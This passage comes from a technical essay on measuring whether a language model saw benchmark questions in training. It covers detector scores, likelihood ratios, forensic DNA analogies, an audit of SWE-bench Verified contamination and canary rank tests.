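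These pools are good for testing a detector, but they don't supply comparison questions for a commercial model. Their text is unseen only by one open model, and it consists of web page excerpts, not exam questions.

### A text-only gate

An evaluator can turn the blind classifier into a check on the comparison questions before running the detector:

1. Combine the benchmark's questions with the unseen ones, remove duplicates from the combined set, and put everything in the same format.
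2. Train several text-only classifiers on most of the questions to predict which pool each came from, keeping near-duplicates together.
3. Test the classifiers on the remaining questions. If any AUC is clearly above 0.5, the unseen questions are the wrong comparison.

The evaluator doesn't need to know which benchmark questions the model saw, because the classifiers only predict which pool an item came from. If the evaluator also has a pool of comparison items that the model saw, that pool has to pass the same check against the unseen pool.

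A classifier test with too few questions can miss real differences between the benchmark and unseen pools. Wang and colleagues tested their classifiers on 1,000 texts from each pool, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.025 on the AUC. In the running example, holding out a fifth of the 500 benchmark questions and an equal number of unseen ones leaves only 100 from each pool for testing, and the margin grows to ±0.08. A measured AUC of 0.50 would then be compatible with a true value of 0.58. The detector's AUC is only 0.60, so differences in the text could account for nearly all of its apparent success. Holding out each fifth in turn, so that every question is tested once, reduces the margin to about ±0.04.

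In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) required their audits to pass a gate like this. In six of their tests, the seen and unseen pools came from different corpora, and text-only classifiers separated them with an AUC of about 0.95. The other checks, including the false-positive rate, all looked normal, and the group had accurately predicted how often an audit would detect contamination. Without the gate, they could have mistaken a detector that distinguished two kinds of writing for one that detected exposure.

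Shihab and colleagues then split a single corpus at random into two sets of 700 texts and trained models further on one of them. The text-only AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.54. They accepted a pair of pools if the 95% interval for the AUC included 0.5 or if the AUC was at most 0.55. This rule is too lenient with small samples, because their wide intervals nearly always include 0.5. The better rule to use is the one from a later round, which required the top of the interval to be no higher than 0.55. In that round, 9 of 12 pairs passed.

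An AUC near 0.5 for the text-only classifier is not enough when the evidence lies in the extreme tail, as it does for a question that scores above 99.9% of unseen ones. LAION-MI was built from captions deliberately selected to be hard to tell apart on average, and *FiMMIA* found the set mostly unaffected by differences between the pools. Das and colleagues nevertheless identified 8.9% of its seen items at a 1% false-positive rate. The two findings are probably compatible, because *FiMMIA* measured average separation while Das and colleagues looked for the rare captions that were easy to identify. The evaluator should therefore also check whether the classifier's most confident predictions are right more often than chance.

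The detector may also respond to text that only resembles something in the training data. Rezaei and Liu (*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, 2022) found that for image classifiers, the false-positive rate on unseen images close to seen ones could be thousands of times the overall rate. They imagine a trial in which an accused developer defends itself by producing such images and showing that the detector flags them too. Their models were small by today's standards, and they engineered some of the images to resemble seen ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over to benchmark questions. The same defence would still work against a language model detector if none of its comparison questions closely resembled anything in the training data.

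### A model that nobody can retrain

Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can bound a detector's false-positive rate for a production model, however good the detector or its comparison items are.

On their definition, that rate is the share of training runs without the item *x* in which the detector would flag *x* anyway. Outsiders lack the data, the exact method and the money for those runs, so they keep the one model they have and vary the item instead:

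Needed: P(detector flags *x*), over models trained without *x*

Measured: P(detector flags *x′*), over other unseen items *x′*, for one model

A detector's false-positive rate on one item can be very different from the rate measured on other unseen items, as Zhang and colleagues show with an example they call the "bad" model. Suppose that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, is always 1 on every unseen item except *x*. On *x*, which was never in the training data, the loss is 0 after half of all training runs and 1 after the other half. A detector that flags any item with a loss below 0.5 has a true false-positive rate of 50% on *x*, but an evaluator who tests it on any number of other unseen items will measure 0%.

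If the detector flags every seen item, a flag on *x* has a true likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.5 = 2, but the evaluator estimates it as 1 / 0, or infinity. No text-only classifier would reveal the error, because the quirk comes from how the model happened to turn out and need not be visible in the wording of *x*.

### Replies to the impossibility argument

One reply is to use siblings that match the suspect question as closely as possible. This removes the crude errors that Das and colleagues found, but it doesn't answer the argument, because the suspect question could still be the one with the quirk. Matched items are also hard to get, and Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that an outside auditor of a closed model generally has none.

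Randomised release does answer it. Suppose a benchmark's authors write 100 interchangeable versions of a question, with different names and numbers, and publish one at random. Later, an evaluator ranks all 100 by their detector scores. If the model's training had nothing to do with the draw, each version is equally likely to be the published one, so the published version has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. More generally, for *N* versions:

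P(published version ranks in the top *k* | unseen) ≤ *k* / *N*

Zhang and colleagues prove that this bound holds even for the bad model. A quirk on one version causes a false alarm only if that version happens to be the published one, and the bound already includes that chance.

The guarantee holds only if the draw is truly random and publishing the question doesn't influence anything else in the training data. Discussion of a popular question could violate the second condition, so the method suits canaries, which are random strings that nobody has reason to discuss. Benchmark authors also have to set this up before release, withholding at least 999 versions to support a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

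For an existing benchmark, the evaluator can instead report a likelihood ratio conditional on a stated population. The ratio then applies to a question drawn at random from that population, not to this particular question. Suppose one unseen question in 1,000 has the quirk from the bad-model example. The detector then flags 1 in 2,000 unseen questions overall, and if it flags every seen question, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 2,000. For a quirky question, the correct ratio is only 2. But an evaluator who can't tell which questions are quirky can reasonably use 2,000, as long as the unseen pool is large enough to include some quirky questions.

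DNA experts make the same kind of statement when they report how common a profile is in a population, without claiming to know anything about the stranger who may have left the trace. Brümmer and de Villiers recommend listing the background assumptions next to the result so others can examine them. If the choice of population is disputable, the evaluator can calculate the ratio for several plausible populations and average the probabilities of the evidence, weighted by how plausible each population is.

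This reply works, but it leaves the false-positive rate for the question itself unknown. That may not matter to a company choosing between models, but a developer accused of cheating could fairly object that the question is unusual in some way the population doesn't capture, and the evaluator couldn't rule this out. The DNA expert is in a stronger position because the biology of inheritance explains why variants are as common as they are in a population, and nobody has a comparable theory of detector scores.

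Zhang and colleagues' claim therefore holds for questions published without randomisation, when outsiders can't retrain the model. The suspect question in the running example is one of these, so the evaluator reports a conditional ratio and states the population it applies to. That population is unseen questions of the same format, subject and difficulty, based on similar public material, that a text-only classifier cannot distinguish from the benchmark's 500 questions. One in a thousand of them would score as high as the suspect question.

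## Turning a detector score into a likelihood ratio

The one-in-a-thousand figure describes only how unseen questions score. To compute the likelihood ratio, we also need to know how seen questions score, which depends on what the detector measures.

### Scores for a single item

Most single-item detectors build on LL(x), the average log-likelihood of a text's tokens. The simplest uses LL(x) as the score. LL(x) is the negative of the average loss, so a lower loss gives a higher score. In all the formulas below, a higher score points towards exposure.

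To allow for texts that are easy to predict anyway, one correction uses zlib, a standard compression program that shortens repetitive text the most:

zlib(x) = LL(x) / (size of x in bytes after compression)

A repetitive question with an LL of −0.5 that compresses to 50 bytes scores −0.01, the same as an ordinary question with an LL of −2.5 that compresses to 250 bytes, so the repetitive question no longer stands out. If exposure raises the ordinary question's LL to −1.5, its score rises to −0.006. The formula divides an average (LL) by a total (compressed size), which pushes the scores of longer texts towards zero, so the comparison items should be about as long as the suspect item. *Fast-MIA* (Takahashi and Ishihara, 2026), which presents a software toolkit for computing such scores, describes a version that uses perplexity, e^(−LL), instead of LL.

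Min-K% looks only at the words that the model found hardest to predict. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, reasoned that an unseen text tends to contain a few very surprising words, and that a seen text contains fewer. Their score takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, a set M, and averages their log probabilities:

Min-K%(x) = (1 / size of M) × Σ log p(token *t* | the tokens before it), for *t* in M

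They tried values of k from 10 to 50 and settled on 20. At that setting, the score for a 40-token question depends on eight tokens, so one odd name or number can change it noticeably. On WikiMIA, their set of old and new Wikipedia pages, the AUC averaged 0.72 across five models, against 0.67 for average loss. The advantage may disappear for short texts, which many benchmark questions are. On 32-token passages, Takahashi and Ishihara measured 0.693 for Min-K% and 0.694 for average loss. (Given how well blind classifiers do on WikiMIA, none of these figures shows that a detector picks up exposure.)

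Kim, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization*, describe Min-K%++ as an improvement that normalises each token's log probability. It replaces log p with

(log p(token *t* | the tokens before it) − μ) / σ

and again averages the lowest k%. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over every token the model could have produced at that position, weighted by how likely each was. A token with a probability of 10% is unremarkable where the model had dozens of plausible continuations, but surprising where it strongly expected a different word.

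ReCaLL measures how the log-likelihood changes when the evaluator puts other text, a prefix *p*, in front of the item:

ReCaLL(x) = LL(x | p) / LL(x)

The prefix consists of texts that the model has not seen, which should disrupt its recall of a memorised text. The model has no such recall of an unseen text. If a seen question's LL falls from −2.0 to −2.2 after the prefix, the question scores 1.1. An unseen question whose LL rises from −2.5 to −2.4 scores 0.96.

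ReCaLL has AUCs above 0.9 on WikiMIA, but Kim and colleagues found that this depends heavily on the prefix. They tried each WikiMIA passage as the prefix for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Most unseen passages gave an AUC above 0.7, but most seen ones gave an AUC close to chance. Earlier tests showed that unseen text from another domain, such as GitHub code placed before Wikipedia pages, works much less well. An evaluator using ReCaLL therefore needs unseen text that resembles the benchmark, and shouldn't reuse that text as comparison items.

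These scores need different levels of access:

| Score | Times the model reads the item | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, zlib, Min-K% | Once | Each token of the item |
| Min-K%++ | Once | The whole vocabulary at every position |
| ReCaLL | Twice, with and without the prefix | Each token of the item |

An interface that returns only text, or only the few most likely tokens, supports none of them. Some detectors need only text. SaMIA, for example, gives the model the start of a passage, samples several continuations and measures how many short word sequences they share with the real one. In Takahashi and Ishihara's test, SaMIA with five continuations per passage took two hours to score a set of passages that average loss scored in 12 seconds, and its AUC was slightly lower (0.655).

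### From two sets of scores to one ratio

Any of these scores can be converted into a likelihood ratio in the same way:

1. Choose the detector and its settings, such as k or the prefix, before scoring the suspect question.
2. Score the unseen comparison items and a set of seen ones.
3. Estimate a density curve for each set. The height of the curve at a given score shows how densely the scores are packed there.
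4. Divide the height of the seen curve at the suspect's score by the height of the unseen curve at the same point.

The seen curve is hard to estimate for a commercial model, because outsiders seldom know of any seen items that resemble the suspect question. The evaluator might have to use one from an open model and assume that exposure shifts scores by a similar amount in both models. This is a big assumption, since the size of the shift depends on the model, the length of the text and how often it appeared in training. The running example treats the shift of 0.36 as known.

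The simplest way to estimate the curves is to fit a normal curve to each set, which takes only a mean and a standard deviation. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are *d* apart, then at a score of *z* the logarithm of the ratio is

log LR = −(z − d)²/2 + z²/2 = d × z − d²/2

For the suspect question, *d* is 0.36 and *z* is 3.09:

log LR = 0.36 × 3.09 − 0.36²/2 ≈ 1.05

LR ≈ 2.9

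A score this high is therefore only about 2.9 times more probable if the model saw the question than if it didn't.

The ratio is sensitive to the widths of the curves. If the standard deviation of the seen scores were 1.1 instead of 1, the ratio would be 4.9, and if it were 0.9, the ratio would be 1.3. The AUC stays between 0.59 and 0.61 in all three cases, so it is little help in telling them apart. With 100 seen items, sampling error alone makes the estimated standard deviation uncertain by about 7%, so an error of 10% would not be unusual.

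A kernel density estimate places a small bump at each comparison score and adds up the bumps, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume a shape for the distribution. This works well where there are many scores. But only one in a thousand scores from unseen items might fall near 3.09, and the height of the curve there depends mostly on exactly where that score fell and how wide the evaluator made the bumps.

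Logistic regression skips the two curves and estimates the odds directly. The evaluator trains it to predict from the score *s* whether a comparison item was seen, and it fits a straight line, *a* + *b* × *s*, to the log odds. Those odds include the proportion of seen items in the training mix, which the evaluator chose and which has nothing to do with the case, so it has to come out again:

log LR = a + b × s − log(number of seen items / number of unseen items)

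Suppose the evaluator in the running example trains on 200 seen questions and 800 unseen ones. With enough data, the regression would give the suspect question a 42% probability of having been seen, or odds of 0.71. Dividing by the training odds of 1 to 4 gives 2.9 again. If the evaluator had trained on 500 of each, the regression would have given a probability of 74%, and the ratio would still have been 2.9. Reporting either percentage as the probability of contamination would be a mistake.

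Garton, Ommen and Carriquiry (2020), in *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence*, remove the prior odds in the same way, but note that this works only if the classifier's output is an estimated probability. Their own classifier, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), didn't meet that condition, so they treated its output as a score and used kernel densities.

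### A p-value of 0.001 and a ratio of 3

The suspect question's percentile gives a p-value of 0.001, the probability that an unseen question would score at least this high. This is weak evidence that the model saw the question, though readers used to significance tests would probably call it strong. Scores above 3.09 are also rare among seen questions, occurring in about 3.2 per thousand, compared with 1 per thousand unseen questions. A score this high is therefore only about three times as likely if the model saw the question.

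The ratio can change enormously with the quality of the detector, while the p-value stays the same because it uses only the unseen curve. If the curves were 3 standard deviations apart (an AUC of 0.98), the suspect's score would be typical of seen questions and the ratio would be about 118. That is close to the maximum for this percentile when both curves are normal and equally wide.

If the curves were 7 standard deviations apart, the same score would be evidence against exposure. Nearly all seen questions would score far higher than 3.09, and that score would be about 18 times more probable for an unseen question, even though it would still be higher than the scores of 99.9% of unseen questions.

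Hardly any score is strong evidence when the detector is as weak as the one in the running example. A question would have to score about 6.6 to reach a likelihood ratio of 10, and only roughly one unseen question in 40 billion scores that high. A typical seen question scores 0.36, which gives a ratio of only 1.07.

### Exact scores and flags

An evaluator could instead report only that the question scored above a threshold. The likelihood ratio for that flag is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. In the running example, it differs from the ratio for the exact score:

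| Share of unseen questions below the score | Ratio for exactly this score | Ratio for any score above it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 1.28 |
| 90% | 1.49 | 1.78 |
| 99% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 99.9% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 99.99% | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The flag's ratio is an average over all the scores above the threshold, weighted by how often unseen questions get them, so a question just above the threshold gets the same ratio as one far above it. With the threshold at the median, for example, a question just above it gets a ratio of 1.28, even though its exact score is slight evidence that the model did not see the question.

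The evidence can be exaggerated if the threshold is set at the suspect question's own score and the report says that only one in a thousand unseen questions did as well. This happens whenever higher scores point more strongly to exposure, because the calculation includes all the higher scores that the question didn't get. In the running example, it gives a likelihood ratio of 3.2 instead of 2.9. With curves 3 standard deviations apart, it would give 464 instead of 118.

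The likelihood ratio for a flag needs only two counts and no assumptions about the shape of the curves. When the comparison pools are small, this advantage may outweigh the lost detail, as long as the evaluator sets the threshold before scoring the suspect question.

### Reference models trained with and without the item

So far, both curves have come from other questions. The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, builds them from other models instead. Researchers train many reference models on random samples of one pool of text, so that about half of the models see any given item. They then do the following for each item:

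1. Compute its score on every reference model.
2. Fit one normal curve to the scores from models that trained on the item and another to the scores from models that didn't.
3. Compute the item's score on the model under investigation, and divide the heights of the two curves at that point.

Suppose an item's loss averages 2.42 on models that saw it and 2.50 on models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If its loss on the suspect model is 2.40, the likelihood ratio is about 6.8.

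This comes close to how Zhang and colleagues defined the hypotheses, which compare the same training set with and without the item. An easy question has a low loss on both groups of models, so its easiness cancels out. A quirk like the one in their "bad" model would also show up as a wide spread of scores among the models that never saw the item. The drawback is that the reference models have to be trained and have to resemble the suspect model, which rules out commercial models.

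Offline LiRA needs less computation because it trains only models without the item. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that this version computes the probability, under the unseen curve, of a score at least as high as the observed one. Despite the method's name, this probability is a p-value, and a value of 0.001 could again correspond to a likelihood ratio of 3.

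In 2025, researchers scaled LiRA to language models by training more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. When each model made one pass through an amount of data suited to its size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.594 with four reference models and 0.678 with 64.

If LiRA's scores followed two normal curves like those in the running example, an AUC of 0.7 would mean a separation of about 0.74. An item scoring above 99.9% of unseen items would then have a likelihood ratio of about 7.5. This is more than twice the ratio for the suspect question, but still modest for a method that needs dozens of retrained models.

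When the researchers trained the 140-million-parameter model on only about 500,000 documents, repetition raised the AUC from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three. A benchmark that leaked into a small post-training set could therefore be much easier to detect than one that appeared once in a web crawl, because a developer may train on the small set several times. The models were small and the texts were web pages, so these figures may not carry over to exam questions and frontier models.

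The researchers also checked how much the verdict on a single document depends on chance. They trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same documents, changing only the random seed that sets their order. The AUC was about 0.75 every time, but many individual verdicts changed. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of the seen documents were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, with about half of the runs flagging each document. At a rate of 0.1%, the same as the suspect question's percentile, about 15% of the correct flags were on documents like these.

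An unstable verdict can still be strong evidence. If the detector flags a document in half of the training runs that include it and in only 1% of the runs that don't, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 50. If it also flags the document in 40% of the runs without it, the ratio is 1.25. The researchers plotted curves for one unstable document, and those with and without it overlapped heavily, which is closer to the second case. The instability does show how much a yes-or-no verdict can depend on which side of a threshold a score falls.

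Reporting the likelihood ratio itself avoids some of this. Jebreel and colleagues repeated LiRA on classifiers for images and purchase records, and found that the sets of records flagged at very low false-positive rates varied greatly between runs. Rankings of the records by likelihood ratio were steadier, but the very top of a ranking from a single run, which matters most to an evaluator with one extreme score, was still unreliable.

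### The forensic dispute over score-based ratios

Pooled comparison questions and LiRA can give different likelihood ratios for the same suspect question. Forensic scientists have argued about a similar problem for years. A fingerprint or shoe print has too many features to model them all, so examiners often use software to reduce the comparison of two prints to a single similarity score. They then calculate a score-based likelihood ratio by dividing the score's density for pairs of prints from the same source by its density for pairs from different sources.

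In *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, Neumann and Ausdemore (2019) reject these ratios as a measure of the weight of evidence, mainly because the result depends on which prints the examiner uses to build the two densities, a choice known as anchoring.

If the examiner compares random pairs of prints from a population, the ratio reflects how rare such a close similarity is, but not how rare the features are. For example, less than 1% of people have AB negative blood and about 40% have O positive, so a match on AB negative should be much stronger evidence. A ratio built from random pairs gives the two matches the same weight because it depends only on whether the types agree.

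Anchoring the densities on the suspect's own prints creates a different problem. If a print must have come from either A or B, the ratio anchored on A's prints can favour B while the ratio anchored on B's prints favours A, even though the evidence is the same. In the most common version, the numerator is anchored on the suspect and the denominator on the crime-scene print, so they describe different evidence. Neumann and Ausdemore conclude that scores may be useful for making decisions with known error rates, but that nobody should use a score-based ratio to update a prior.

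Hepler and colleagues showed in a 2012 study of handwriting that different ways of constructing the ratio can give different sizes and even favour different sides. Garton and colleagues accept this. In one of their own examples, the ratio for the full evidence is about 3 × 10¹⁹ times the score-based one. They still defend score-based ratios, because such cases are rare and large errors usually make the evidence look weaker than it is.

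The argument rests on bounds that hold for any score, given its assumptions about how the evidence arises. When the defence is right, the full ratio exceeds α times the score-based ratio with a probability of at most 1/α. This is because the score-based ratio is the average of the full ratios among innocent cases with that score, and at most 1/α of a set of positive numbers can be more than α times their average. A matching bound applies when the prosecution is right. With α = 10, the full ratio is then at least a tenth of the score-based ratio with a probability of at least 90%.

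The averaging argument also applies to benchmarks. The full evidence would be every token probability and everything known about the question, and the score summarizes it in one number. If the two curves are right, at most one in ten unseen questions that score exactly 3.09 could have a full ratio above 29. But this doesn't answer a developer who says that a particular question is misleading. If the score-based ratio is large and the question is in fact unseen, Garton and colleagues have no useful limit on how far below it the full ratio could be. They can only say that large ratios are rare in innocent cases.

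Anchoring also matters for benchmarks. Suppose two questions both score 3.09, and exposure raises each question's score by 0.36 on average. One is formulaic and would average 2.9 on models that never saw it, while the other would average 2.0. If each question's score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.4, LiRA would give the formulaic question a ratio of 1.02 and the other a ratio of 7.7. Pooling the questions gives both a ratio of 2.9 because that method uses only the score.

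Neumann and Ausdemore are right that the pooled ratio doesn't measure the weight of all the evidence about a question. The evaluator can still correctly report it as conditional on a stated population, but should use item-specific curves when someone can train the models they require. Matching comparison questions to the suspect question on difficulty and wording brings the pooled ratio closer to the item-specific one.

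### Capping ratios in the tails

The formula *d* × *z* − *d*²/2 has no upper limit. With curves 3 standard deviations apart, a question that scores 6 would have a ratio of about 730,000. The evaluator would have no comparison questions near that score, so the ratio would come entirely from the assumption that the scores keep following a normal curve.

Data is already scarce at the suspect question's score. With 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen comparison questions, the evaluator could expect about three seen questions and one unseen question to score higher than 3.09. From those four questions alone, the 95% interval for the flag's ratio would run from about 0.24 to 158. Garton and colleagues used 10,000 simulated cases for each hypothesis, and still used only fairly simple data because modelling the tails accurately without assuming a shape quickly requires too much computation.

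Capping the likelihood ratio stops the evaluator from claiming stronger evidence than the comparison items can support. Correct likelihood ratios average 1 among unseen items, so at most one unseen item in *k* can have a ratio of *k* or more. Checking whether a method is correct when it reports a ratio of 10,000 would therefore take far more than 10,000 unseen items. An evaluator with 1,000 unseen items could reasonably cap all ratios at 1,000.

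Uncertainty in the false-positive rate sets a stricter cap. If none of *n* unseen questions scores as high as the suspect, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is still about 3/*n*. Even if every seen question scored that high, the data would support a flag ratio of only *n*/3, or about 333 for 1,000 questions. For the same reason, very small ratios need a lower limit, set by the number of seen questions.

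Labelling errors can lower the cap further. Suppose 1% of the supposedly unseen questions had in fact leaked into the training data. The unseen curve would then contain a copy of the seen curve at 1% of its height, so the true ratio between the two pools could not exceed 100 at any score. A normal curve fitted to the unseen pool could miss those few high scores and produce a ratio in the thousands. An evaluator who can't rule out a 1% labelling error rate among the unseen questions should cap the ratio at 100, whatever the size of the pool, and state in the report that the figure is a cap. The suspect question's ratio of 2.9 is far below these limits.

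## Match probabilities for reproduced text, canaries and watermarks

The suspect question's ratio is only 2.9 because seen and unseen questions get similar scores. The evidence can be much stronger when a model recites a long answer word for word, since a model that never trained on the answer would hardly ever produce it. Similarly, when a suspect's DNA profile matches a trace, experts report a match probability, which is the chance that some other person would have this profile, given that the suspect has it. If the true source is certain to match, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the match probability.

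### Match probabilities for DNA

A DNA profile records two variants at each of several markers, one from each parent. If two variants of a marker make up fractions *a* and *b* of the copies in a population, and people inherit their two copies independently, a fraction 2*ab* of people have one of each. A forensic expert calculates this fraction for each marker and multiplies the results. For ten markers with two different variants at each, all with a frequency of 10%, the answer is (2 × 0.1 × 0.1)¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷.

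This is too small if the real culprit shares ancestors with the suspect. Balding and Nichols (1994), in *DNA profile match probability calculation*, point out that ignoring kinship is consistently unfair to innocent suspects, although the effect is usually small. Finding a variant in the suspect is a sign that it may be common among people of similar ancestry. The corrected formula for a marker with two different variants is

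match probability = 2 × (F + (1 − F)a) × (F + (1 − F)b) / ((1 + F)(1 + 2F))

where F, between 0 and 1, measures how closely related people in the same subpopulation are compared with the population as a whole. When F is 0, the formula gives 2*ab* again. Course notes from the Summer Institute in Statistical Genetics suggest an F of 2% when the suspect and the alternative culprit are both white and British. In the example, this raises the match probability for each marker from 2% to 2.6%, and for all ten markers from 1 in 10¹⁷ to about 1 in 6 × 10¹⁵.

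Close relatives matter far more, because at any marker a brother has a one in four chance of having inherited the same two copies as the suspect. His match probability is about 31% per marker, or 1 in 106,000 for all ten. A lecture titled *Interpretation of DNA evidence as a paradigm for speaker recognition* uses rounder figures, 1 in 100 for a brother and 1 in a million for an unrelated man. With those figures, one untested brother leaves as much doubt as 10,000 untested unrelated men, if each was equally suspect beforehand.

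### The probability of a string

The equivalent for text is the probability that a model never exposed to the item would produce the string when given the same prompt. A language model generates one token at a time, so this is a product:

P(string) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The probability that a model generates a particular string of *L* tokens after a given prompt is e^(L × LL), where LL is the average log-likelihood per token. An expert can multiply the frequencies of DNA markers only if the markers are independent, but multiplying token probabilities doesn't require independence because each one already takes the earlier tokens into account.

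The evaluator can't use the suspect model's own probabilities to estimate how likely a match would be without exposure, because exposure may have raised them. The estimate requires an unexposed model of similar ability, such as an open model whose training data can be searched to confirm that the item is absent. A model released before the item was published is certainly unexposed, but it is probably less capable. It would then give a correct answer too low a probability, which would make the evidence of exposure look too strong.

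Unexposed models will also give different probabilities. If three of them give 1 in 10⁴, 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10¹², the average is about 1 in 30,000, and nearly all of it comes from the first model. An average over uncertain match probabilities depends mostly on the largest ones, which is why the course notes recommend a generous F.

The calculation also has to use the same sampling settings as the test. Suppose an unexposed model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 60%. The product of these probabilities is about 1 in 120 billion. But if the interface always picks the most probable token, the model will produce this string every time. In that case, the evaluator should ignore the product and count how many unexposed models produce the string.

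A more direct method is to prompt the suspect model in the same way for comparable answers published after its training cut-off, and count how often it produces one word for word. This needs no second model, but it can't establish very small probabilities, because even no matches in 1,000 attempts leaves an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the probability that an exposed model would produce the string, which may be far below 1. If exposed models produce it 5% of the time and unexposed models once in a million, reproducing the string gives a ratio of 50,000. Failing to reproduce it gives a ratio of about 0.95, which is almost no evidence that the item was unseen.

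### Conventions and hints as relatives

Programmers who fix the same bug in the same project often write the same line because they follow the same conventions. A model trained on other code has learned those conventions too. They make a match more likely than the length of the string suggests, just as shared ancestry makes a DNA match more likely.

A hint in the prompt makes a model more likely to produce the text without having trained on it, so a match is weaker evidence, much as a DNA match is when the other suspect is a brother. If the prompt contains the answer, the likelihood ratio is 1, as it is for identical twins, because the model can copy the answer whether or not it saw it in training. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that reads "repeat:" followed by a random string. Any competent model will return the string, so the match is no evidence of training, however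 long or random the string is.

They propose a rough bound on the false-positive rate for reproduced text:

false-positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible outputs

A long passage of a news article has so many plausible alternatives that trying a few dozen prompts barely raises the probability of a chance match. But the bound assumes that plausible outputs are about equally likely, which is a poor assumption for code. One obvious bug fix may have most of the probability even if a thousand others would work. Token probabilities handle this better because they measure how obvious the fix is.

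### The SWE-bench Verified audit

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified relied on reproduced text. For each task, GPT-5 received the task's ID and description, the original bug fix (the "gold patch") and the tests. It then had up to 15 turns to draw this information out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 could rewrite the instructions, supply the first words of the reply and change its approach after each response.

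A judge model rated how much new information about the task each response contained. When a case received the highest rating, a second judge checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the one example per model that the company published. These examples differ a lot in strength.

GPT-5.2 received a task ID and a hint that Django, a web framework, "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It named the right file and method, and proposed returning early if the username or password was missing. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch. The two added lines match, but GPT-5.2 put them in a different place, before the code that looks for the username under a custom field name, so they would reject some valid logins. The answer looks more like a reconstruction from the hint than a memorized copy.

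Suppose the two lines contain 12 tokens and an unexposed model, given the same hint, assigns each token a probability of 80%. The match probability is then about 1 in 15, so the likelihood ratio is at most 15. Because the judges also accepted the misplaced lines, the match probability should cover every output they would have accepted. The evaluator could estimate it by having the same judges rate answers from unexposed models.

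Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a 13-word comment from Astropy, an astronomy package, and the code beneath it. The prompt described the topic but not the wording. If an unexposed model gave each of 16 tokens a probability of 20%, the match probability would be about 1 in 150 billion. This is overwhelming evidence that the model had seen the comment somewhere. But the gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before anyone wrote the fix. A model trained only on an earlier copy of Astropy could have reproduced them. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1 for the question of whether the model saw the benchmark item or only its public source.

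**Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task ID and a request for the full text. It described the bug, which let usernames end in a line break, and reproduced both changed lines with their line numbers. A programmer who knew about the bug could predict the short repair, but a model guessing which of 5,000 past Django fixes the ID referred to would be right once in 5,000 attempts. This is the best of the three examples, but the number in the ID also identifies the change in Django's own repository, so the model may have learned the fix there.

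OpenAI found other signs of exposure. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not explicitly require. In its reasoning, the model placed the parameter in roughly the right version of Django. Again, the public release notes could explain this.

The audit is strong evidence that answers or their sources had leaked into training. It covered models from three developers, and in the best examples the models gave details well beyond those in the prompts. OpenAI also ran its pipeline on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where signs of contamination were much rarer and no model produced a complete gold patch. A pipeline that routinely gave models the answers should have done so there too. The comparison is only a rough control, because the two benchmarks' patches may not be equally easy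 to guess.

The main weakness is that GPT-5 had the answer while asking the questions. It could leak part of a patch by using a distinctive term, asking a leading question or encouraging a close guess. Even if it replied only "warmer" or "colder", fourteen replies could carry 14 bits of information, which could multiply the chance of a correct final answer by up to 2¹⁴, or about 16,000. Ordinary sentences can carry much more, and every extra turn also gives the tested model another attempt. The second judge was meant to catch such leaks, but OpenAI doesn't report how often either judge made mistakes, or how a model known not to have seen the benchmark performed.

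A decoy test would measure the leak. For some tasks, the auditors would give GPT-5 a different working fix that had never appeared online and was about as easy to guess as the original. If the target models produced the decoys as often as the real patches, reproducing the real patches would not be evidence of exposure. The decoy rate would also estimate the match probability of the whole procedure, including the judges' errors.

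### The rank test for random canaries

A benchmark's authors can avoid estimating a match probability by setting it before release. As with interchangeable questions, they can randomise which canary they release by publishing one of *N* random strings. An evaluator later ranks all *N* by the probability that a model assigns to each. The method descends from *The Secret Sharer* (2018), which inserted random canaries into training data and compared a model's perplexity on them with its perplexity on equivalent strings that were left out.

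Zhang and colleagues' proof that an unseen canary ranks in the top *k* with a probability of at most *k*/*N* is short:

1. Take any one model that training without the canary could have produced. It puts the *N* candidates in some order, and at most *k* of them can be in the top *k*.
2. The draw had no influence on this model, so each candidate is equally likely to be the published one. The chance that the published one is in the top *k* is therefore at most *k*/*N*.
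3. The same limit holds for every such model, so it also holds for the average over all of them.

The proof makes no assumption about how the model works, and needs no other unseen questions. But a first place among 1,000 candidates is not automatically a likelihood ratio of 1,000. When the false-positive rate is exactly 1/*N*, the ratio is

LR = N × P(model ranks the canary first | it trained on the canary)

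The second factor depends on how much training raises the canary's score. If the scores of seen and unseen strings follow normal curves of equal width, the results for 1,000 candidates are:

| Shift from training, in standard deviations | Chance that a trained model ranks the canary first | Likelihood ratio for first place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 0.94 | 1.5% | 15 |
| 2 | 12% | 120 |
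| 4 | 76% | 760 |

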